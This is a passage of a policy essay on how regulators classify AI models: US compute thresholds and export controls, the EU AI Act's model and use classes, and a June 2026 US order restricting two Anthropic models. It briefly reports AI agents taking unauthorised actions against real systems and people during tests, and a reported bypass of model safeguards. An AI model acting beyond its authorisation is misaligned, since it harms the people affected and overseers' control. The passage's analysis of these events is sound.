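The entry did not apply to published weights. BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, had reached a similar conclusion. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) summarises that report. The exemption meant that a developer with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to one company in Brazil, but not to publish them for everybody.

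The threshold could also move. The entry did not cover an unpublished model that was no more capable than the best published one, because a thief would have no reason to steal it. Officials would set the new threshold by estimating how many operations it takes to train a model that matches the best published model's results on a set of widely used benchmarks. The proxy therefore depended in part on the tests of capability that it was meant to replace. A foreign company could also free US models from control by publishing a better one, much as foreign computers had helped to push up the MTOPS limits.

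Companies often train a finished model further for a particular job, so BIS also had to decide how to count that training. For an unpublished model, all the operations counted. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and then with another 2 × 10²⁵, would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and enter the class. If somebody privately trained a published model further, the result stayed outside the class as long as the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was larger. If matching that model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 25% would be 10²⁵, so the fixed allowance of 2 × 10²⁵ would apply. If it took 2 × 10²⁶, the allowance would rise to 5 × 10²⁵.

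These allowances did not depend on the purpose of the further training. A company that used 10²⁴ operations to teach a published model to write exploits would stay far below them, while one that used 3 × 10²⁵ to train it for customer service in forty languages would exceed the fixed allowance.

The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet. A company in a country that could not receive the weights could still send requests to the same model on a US server, and 4E091 did not limit what the company could ask for. Under the limitation test, the entry restricted who could hold and alter a model but let the developer set each user's scope. Just Security treats a model's answers as a separate national security problem because they may contain controlled technical information whatever happens to the weights.

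No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091. In May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would repeal the rule. BIS did not formally rescind the regulations until November 2026, in a document that also restricted data centres serving Chinese companies. BIS confirmed then that it had never enforced the regulations, so there is no record of how companies would have counted their operations or which licences BIS would have refused.

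### Training compute as a proxy for capability

DeepSeek's V3 showed a weakness in the proxy before BIS published the rule. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a thirtieth of the 4E091 threshold and about a third of CSIS's figure for GPT-4, an older model that V3 outperformed on standard tests. BIS's evidence was for models of a fixed design, but designs keep changing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress now comes increasingly from more efficient algorithms and better model designs as well as from computing power.

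MTOPS limits on computer speed became too low as ordinary computers improved, and the government could fix that by raising them. A limit on training computation can also become too high, because efficiency gains reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Suppose that this requirement halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in January 2027, so a regulator who wanted to keep controlling that ability would have to lower the limit to a quarter of its original level. Over the same two years, cheaper chips would let developers train more commercial models with over 10²⁶ operations, and those developers would want the limit raised.

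Distillation is another way to stay under the limit. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which can give it some of the stronger model's ability with much less training. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations generates the answers, and a smaller model is trained on them with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The smaller model is far below the limit. The rule counted training operations but left out the "collection and curation" of training data, which could plausibly include generating the answers. *Beyond Export Controls*, a 2025 university policy paper by May, describes distillation as one of DeepSeek's ways around US controls on chips and weights. In 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from US models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

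Developers can also improve results after training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and often does better on hard problems if it can write more of them. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a thousand-token answer and 2 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens of reasoning. A user could pay for the million tokens if the shorter answer fails to solve the problem. None of these operations count towards the 10²⁶ training threshold, although they may affect whether the model finds a security flaw. Training compute also does not determine which tools a model has or how often it succeeds, and both are part of a capability as defined here.

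Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is newer evidence. Moonshot released its weights on 27 July 2026, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places it within one generation of the leading US models. Earlier that year, Moonshot's president said that the company could not simply add computing power and had to concentrate on research and efficiency (Fortune, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). K3 shows that limits on chips did not keep a Chinese developer far from the frontier. It is weaker evidence against the 10²⁶ line, because a company with few chips can still reach a high total by training for longer. The president's statement also suggests that the chip limits had a real effect and that computing power still matters.

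A compute threshold is easiest to defend as a way to choose which models to examine closely. Regulators can't do this for every new model, and the largest training runs are a sensible place to start. The amount of compute is known before training ends, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. The threshold doesn't have to show whether a model is dangerous, because the examination will do that. The EU's 10²⁵ threshold works partly on this principle, and China's 2026 draft list has a 10²⁶ threshold.

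Suppose that developers release 300 models in a year and a threshold selects 20 of them for testing. Tests show that 7 are dangerous and clear the other 13, whose developers lose a few weeks. If 3 more dangerous models fall below the threshold, nobody tests them. Testing can therefore correct the threshold's false alarms but not its misses, and efficiency gains, distillation and longer reasoning all add to the misses. A regulator who uses compute as a filter needs another way to select small models for testing, such as a high benchmark score or a report of misuse.

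Unlike a filter of this kind, 4E091 required an export licence for a model that crossed the threshold, and BIS would presume against granting one for most of the world. The only test result that could take a model out of the class was the comparison with the best published model.

### After the weights are public

Published weights are mostly outside US export law, regardless of the number of training operations. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes widely disseminated software, as a Harvard Law Review essay explains. The US government could change that rule for US developers, although it might face the First Amendment arguments that Bernstein raised about source code. It has less power over files that a Chinese company has put online. Just Security points out that a ban can't recall weights such as K3's once people have downloaded them. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports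 that Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, doubts that courts would clearly allow the government to stop US companies from using such weights. In his view, a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. Officials do have a transaction to regulate if a company needs a contract with Moonshot to sell access to K3.

Restricting open models from US developers would also have a drawback. Governments, universities and small companies that can't afford to build a leading model would still want one to adapt, and Just Security expects them to turn to Chinese models.

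Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible chokepoint, because large models need them for both training and running. Fortune notes that companies using open models have to rent AI chips from cloud providers. The November 2026 rule on data centres applies to such rentals.

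The rule applies only to large computers, starting at a combined processing performance of 12,000,000. Suppose a published model runs on sixteen H100s. Their combined performance is about 253,000, or 2% of the threshold. A limit set at the threshold could slow a company that wants to train a successor or serve millions of people, but a small group that wants the model to find one security flaw could rent the sixteen chips and stay far below it.

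## The EU AI Act: classes of use and models without a fixed use

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act at first sorted AI systems mainly by the use their makers intended, whereas limits on computing power classify a model regardless of its use. General-purpose models have no single intended use, so lawmakers added a second set of rules that classify the model itself. A model can therefore belong to one class while the products built on it belong to others.

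### Classes based on intended purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act prohibits a few practices, such as scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. It allows "high-risk" systems if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. It places few or no requirements on most other systems.

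The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

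In the second case the class depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends (the provider is, broadly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name). Officials establish the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents. As with mass-market encryption products, how a company sells the software affects its class, so an examiner could not classify it from the software alone.

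This works well enough for a program that someone built to screen job applicants, because the description and the software match. It works badly for general-purpose models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, a legal analysis without a dataset, identify four differences between the two kinds of AI:

- **Range of uses:** Programs for hiring, lending and choosing tenants raise similar worries about fairness and transparency. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, legal documents and software, each with different risks.
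- **Testing:** An evaluator can test a credit-scoring program on past borrowers whose repayment record is known. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its benchmark scores often say little about how it does on a particular job.
- **Areas of law:** General-purpose models raise questions about copyright, defamation and weapons that older systems seldom did, and each area has its own experts.
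- **Division of work:** One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, so it is harder to establish who is responsible for a harm.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. If a system's class depended on its declared purpose, a provider could avoid the high-risk class by declaring no specific purpose. If every possible use counted, a chatbot's provider would have to meet the requirements for recruitment, exam marking and border control. The member states' governments first proposed to apply high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models that November, but in December the negotiators agreed on some duties for all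 general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

### The rules for models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. A general-purpose system is a product that is based on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes.

The definition does not give a number for "significant generality". In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggested two indications: that training the model took more than 10²³ operations, and that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission therefore uses partly computing power and type of output to identify a class that the Act defines by range of tasks.

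A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations is above this threshold but would have been below the US threshold of 10²⁶. DeepSeek's V3 is below both.

A developer may contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities despite the amount of compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The EU can therefore cover capable small models that a compute threshold alone would miss, if officials notice them.

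Developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy. They must also document each model and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and carries no systemic risk. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The developer must test the model too, including by trying to make it misbehave. A code of practice, covered in a later section, lists the risks to assess. None of these duties specifies which tasks a particular user may use the model for.

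### Which rules apply now

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The regulation postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which set the rules for classifying systemic-risk models and the main duties of model developers.

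| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on certain systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
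| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

Lawmakers added the rules for models last, but those rules are in force before the high-risk requirements that the Act began with. The National Law Review notes that the requirements for some high-risk uses, including employment, moved from August 2026 to December 2027.

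Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. A provider that replaces the model inside its product every few months would have to decide each time whether the change was significant.

### One model as a writing aid and a recruiter

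Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. In January 2028 a software company launches a writing aid based on it. The company's instructions, advertisements and contracts describe only drafting and editing, and they all exclude recruitment, so the writing aid is not high-risk.

An employer buys the writing aid to draft letters. Later it gives the program 300 job applications and tells it to score each from 1 to 100 and list the best twenty. Annex III includes systems for evaluating job candidates. Under Article 25, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The employer has therefore become the provider of a high-risk system just by writing a new prompt.

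| | Drafting letters | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer's original weights | The same weights |
| Class of the model | General-purpose, presumed systemic risk | The same class |
| Class of the system | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Provider of the system | The software company | The employer |

Having a manager make the final choice would probably not keep the tool out of the high-risk class. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human decides. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect the class under the draft guidelines. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability usually involves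 profiling.

When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must normally supply documentation, describe known limitations and give technical access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and added fines for neglecting them. The duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company did so here, so the employer would have to show without its help that the system was accurate and properly documented, which few employers could do.

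If the software company instead advertises its product as an assistant for any office task and excludes recruitment only in the terms of service, it would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, even for customers who only draft letters. The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use, especially if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in one sentence of the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

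DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user, not the general-purpose AI provider, defines the intended purpose of tools such as ChatGPT, because users decide what to do with them. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, companies can't be sure which of them must comply.

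The classification also does little to limit what the writing aid can do. The employer could ask it to edit a short summary of each application and score how persuasively the applicant describes their experience out of ten, and could then sort the scores in a spreadsheet. Each request looks like a question about writing, but together they let the employer rank the applicants. The software company could stop the writing aid from working on any job application, but then applicants couldn't use it to improve their own.

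### How twenty jurisdictions define the class

Few other governments have copied the EU's class of general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that do not host a leading AI developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They coded each definition and provision from the original text, partly with AI assistance, and asked outside experts to check the results for each jurisdiction.

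They found 101 relevant documents, of which 42 define general-purpose AI or a similar class. Some contain several definitions, for a total of 52. Just over two-thirds of the definitions indicate breadth by listing types of content and do not mention the ability to do a variety of tasks. Eighteen define only generative AI, by what it produces. A program that can write only weather bulletins would fit such a definition because it generates text, even though it is not general-purpose.

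Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one definition. In fifteen of them, a model falls within the class if it matches a written description, produces a certain kind of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also have a capability trigger and let officials designate a model. Definitions would matter most in binding laws, but only 5 of the 20 binding laws in the study contain one, compared with nearly half of the non-binding documents.

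The counts depend partly on the method. The researchers drew their features of general-purpose AI from sources that included the EU Act, so it isn't surprising that only the EU's definitions mention all six. They also included documents that define only generative AI, which could have exaggerated the emphasis on outputs. They repeated the main analysis without the twelve documents that relied only on such definitions, but the pattern held. The sample was not random and left out the United States, China and all defence rules.

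The study also counted 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use, such as manipulating people, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. None of the 127 specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. A government that wanted to prohibit models with advanced hacking ability, for example, could not copy a threshold from any of them.

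### Classifying uses

Safety engineers traditionally judge a system in the setting where people use it, which for a self-driving car includes the roads, the speed limits and the weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. "Upstream" safety concerns a model before anyone has chosen an application, for instance whether it will explain how to make a bomb.

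Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024) that the main defences against misuse belong downstream, outside the model. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may ask the recipient to open a file for a project due today, as an honest colleague might. The harm is in the file, which the model isn't given. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, including ordinary marketing. For phishing, the main defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, according to Narayanan and Kapoor.

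They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern biology in general, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. This is the same problem of an excluded task being built from permitted ones. Their view that the information was readily available anyway is less convincing now, since several companies added safeguards against biological weapons to their models in 2025.

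Wang and colleagues also recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences. They warn that companies can design around a technical rule. Their example is an EU law that covered crops altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and may be at least as risky. Nvidia's A800 was a similar response to the US chip controls.

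However, their objection that a compute threshold could cover harmless climate models does not apply to the EU's threshold. The Act applies the 10²⁵ presumption only to general-purpose models, and a model that only simulates the climate is not general-purpose.

Classifying uses works best if somebody can check the use before it does harm. An inspector can visit an employer, and a scanner can stop an email before anyone opens it. An official can't make a similar check when a user privately asks a model to find a security flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that developers monitor accounts instead, because hundreds of requests reveal more about a user's purpose than one does. Developers can do this only if they run the model themselves or require others who host it to monitor too.

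### Classifying models

The main argument for classifying models is that their dangerous capabilities come from training and carry over to every product built on them. Examining one product may not reveal those capabilities. A regulator who looked only at a writing aid, for example, would have no reason to test whether its model could break into computers. Schwab and colleagues add that an examiner can test a capability before release, while officials can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has violated it.

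Some harms also occur without any harmful purpose. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two leading developers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about deliberate misuse and applies less directly to these cases. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures should apply to the model and others to the product or its setting.

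Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, on three conditions:

1. A rule on uses would be impractical.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Biological weapons could meet all three, because a penalty after a pandemic would come too late. Drafting emails would fail the first, since email scanners already offer a practical defence.

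Capability thresholds still need a test and a passing score, and governments have supplied few of either. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, 90 of which let organisations assess themselves. Most provisions name a type of test but don't set a benchmark or define failure. Only two call for uplift studies, which a regulator needs to tell whether a model that scores high on a biology test would help anyone build a weapon.

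The EU's newest prohibition covers systems by both purpose and capability. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design or capabilities. A general image generator can therefore keep the capability if the provider adds reasonable safeguards, such as filters.

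This works better for images than for most of the tasks considered so far. A model can't determine whether the person in a picture consented, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a correction to their essay. But a developer can block all nude images without taking away much that customers need. Programmers would lose far more if a model refused to look for flaws in software.

### Classifying companies

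In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a third approach, entity-based regulation, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It would place special duties on a large AI developer as a whole, according to a measure such as its annual spending on AI research and development. The developer decides how to train, test, secure and release its models, and may use them internally for months before release.

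A class defined by company spending does well on the recognition test, because an auditor can check spending from a company's accounts. It also avoids some weaknesses of compute thresholds. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion a year and a company spends $1.5 billion. The company's duties would cover a small model that it distilled from a larger one, and any gains from letting a model reason for longer. But they could also cover its spam filter, unless the law limited them to certain activities. A rival that spent $300 million and trained an equally capable model would be exempt. Regulators couldn't ignore that possibility, given Moonshot's progress with limited computing power.

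California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines the approaches by covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU uses company ownership mainly to decide who supervises a system. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office would supervise the applicant-ranking tool if the model's developer sold it, while a national authority would supervise it if the employer became the provider. The requirements for the tool would be the same in both cases.

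Rules on developers also have less effect after a developer publishes a model's weights. If the employer downloaded Moonshot's K3 and used it to rank applicants, a duty on Moonshot would not control that use, but the Act would still make the employer the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 the employer would also need a written agreement with Moonshot about the information and technical help needed to comply, because the Act's exemption for free open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

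## The June 2026 US order on two named Anthropic models

The EU's classes are in published law, so a developer can at least read them in advance. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department instead restricted two AI models by name, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a private letter to their developer, Anthropic. The controls lasted eighteen days.

### From the letter to the return of access

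Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted security partners and has fewer. The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. That included the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Woodward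 and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

A second letter, on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for providing Mythos to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The listed organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable in place.

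On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. It still provided Mythos only to a limited group and continued to coordinate with the government on adding partners, although it no longer needed a licence to add them.

### The military-intelligence rule

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence. One of the two powers it relied on was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

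The other power was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), by four members of Congress, cites it once under Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations and once, correctly, under Title 15.) Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the regulations if it knows the item is for a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries, including Iran and North Korea. Paragraph (b) lets BIS impose the requirement by notice if it sees an unacceptable risk of such use or of diversion to it. BIS then reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic could not have expected to get licences easily.

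A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use is developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on listed military items in support of one of these organisations. A Canadian law firm that asks Fable to summarise a contract meets neither definition.

The government could answer that the firm might pass its access on. The rule does mention diversion, and an officer in Moscow could open an account through a company in Lisbon. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for the risk. But it found no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The diversion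 argument would also justify restricting US customers, since the officer could borrow one of their accounts just as easily, but the order did not restrict them.

### Deemed exports

Export law also applies to some transfers inside the United States. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export, known as a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

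Suppose an engineer who was born in Brazil and later became a Portuguese citizen works in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If her employer shows her a controlled design, the law treats this as an export to Portugal, and the rules for Portugal determine whether the employer needs a licence. If she becomes a permanent US resident, she is no longer a foreign person and the employer needs no licence. A deemed re-export is a similar release in another country, for example by a German company to a Turkish employee.

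Employers usually manage deemed exports with a technology control plan, which covers who may see what, logging and staff training. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, an article from late 2025, recommends such plans for AI companies, whose unreleased models may have fewer safeguards than the public versions. A plan works because an employer knows its employees' nationalities. The June letter extended the deemed-export rule to customers, about whom Anthropic might know little more than an email address and a payment card.

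Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter removed that obstacle for Mythos two weeks later.

### Two product names and no class

The published accounts of the letter mention no ECCN for either model. Section 744.22 does not require one, because it applies to unlisted items too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* states that no export restrictions had previously applied to access to the models.

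The only entry written for AI models, 4E091, covered model weights, and BIS never enforced it. If the regulations covered Fable and Mythos at all, Anthropic could in practice treat them much like unlisted EAR99 goods until the letter arrived.

The letter restricted "the Mythos or Fable models" and defined no class of capability. The name Fable 5 makes the product easy to identify, but it would not help another developer decide whether its own model was too dangerous to export. Anthropic also could not tell from the name which changes to Fable would release it from the restriction. The members of Congress asked Lutnick what distinguished these models from others, whether his department had tested all models against one standard, and what would lead it to lift the restriction.

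Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS officials had identified the technical features that concerned them, they could have defined a class by publishing a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items without a regular entry. Other developers could then have compared their models with the published thresholds.

Suitable tests were becoming available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 that Britain's AI Security Institute and the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in July 2026. One benchmark asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A class with a threshold of 10 flaws would have separated K3 from those models,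 although a single benchmark of 41 tasks leaves wide uncertainty.

But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards before testing them. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so they would presumably get the same score on such a test, and better safeguards would not lower it. A capability threshold could therefore have justified imposing the controls, but it could not explain why the government lifted them eighteen days later.

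Lutnick gave other reasons for lifting them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his reference to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, his letter also relied on three commitments:

- Anthropic would actively look for security risks and deal with them.
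- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The government had accepted new access restrictions and a promise of cooperation as sufficient, and none of these changes required the underlying model to lose any ability.

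### Is access to a model an export?

A customer uses Fable by sending a prompt to the computers that run the model and receiving a reply. Anthropic did not send customers the model's weights. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, access to the running model, and the content of its answers.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Controlling them would affect foreign employees who work with them, but not ordinary users, who never receive them.

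It is much less clear that access is an export. BIS had long advised companies that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code, and Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on BIS's website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Congress would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power. The November 2026 rule on data centres does not settle the question either, because its licence requirement applies to the chips.

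The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the word "release". If access to Fable does not release technology, the Commerce Department had no power to restrict foreign users inside the United States. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code.

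The essay uses ordinary software to answer a likely objection from the department, that users can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release.

This argument is convincing when applied to someone who asks Fable a few questions. It is weaker when applied to a company that collects millions of answers to train a rival model, since that company obtains some of Fable's capabilities. But a limit on bulk collection would deal with that company without cutting off everyone else.

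The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information for developing, producing or using an item, and a person who gets an answer clearly receives the information in it. Rozenshtein finds this argument plausible for answers that help with cyberattacks. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter restricted whole models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

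Even for hacking, the argument covers less than it seems to, because the entries on intrusion software exclude exploits themselves and vulnerability disclosure. A working exploit that an AI model wrote for a foreign researcher might therefore fall outside those entries.

Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the need for a judge to rule.

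### Who exports a model's answer?

The Just Security article from late 2025 reports tests of how models from four leading US developers answered the Law Reform Institute's questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment. Using only straightforward questions, the testers got information from every model that would probably be controlled in at least one category. They did not build anything to check whether the information was correct, so the tests show that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers were.

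If a user in another country receives such an answer, the exporter under US dual-use rules is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" sending the item. The article concludes that this is the company that develops the model and gives the user access, because the user only receives the information and the model is not a person. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

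Take the lathe with a repeatability of 1.0 micrometres, just outside entry 2B001. A user gives a model the drawings and asks how to make the lathe more accurate. The model proposes a different bearing layout and a correction for heat, which together would improve the figure to 0.8 micrometres. The lathe would then fall inside the entry, and the answer might be controlled technology for developing it. Before sending it, the company would have to settle three questions:

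1. Has somebody already published the information? If the model has only repeated a textbook, the answer is probably exempt. A new design that combines several sources may not be, and sending it to one user does not count as publishing it.
2. Does the information meet the technical definition in the control list? An expert may need hours to decide.
3. Who is the user, and where? The article's examples are a Canadian in Canada, who might need no licence; a South African in the United States, to whom the answer might be a deemed export; and a Russian in Russia, to whom the law might forbid sending it at all.

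The company has a few seconds to decide, and the user can lie about the third question.

Automatic filters would help only partly. Suppose a company's models give a million technical answers a day, and 100 of them contain controlled information. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would miss 5 controlled answers and flag 10,094 answers, 95 of them correctly. If an expert took two hours to review each flagged answer, the company would need about 2,500 experts working eight-hour days. A user could also split a design across separate conversations about bearings, heat and control software, so that no single answer contained all of it.

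The company could instead block every question about machine tools, aerospace and other controlled fields, but it would lose many legitimate customers. The article recommends that the government set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, and consider whether foreign models already give the same answers. Officials would then have to define classes of answer, a narrower task than classifying a whole model.

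### The government's reasons and the critics' case

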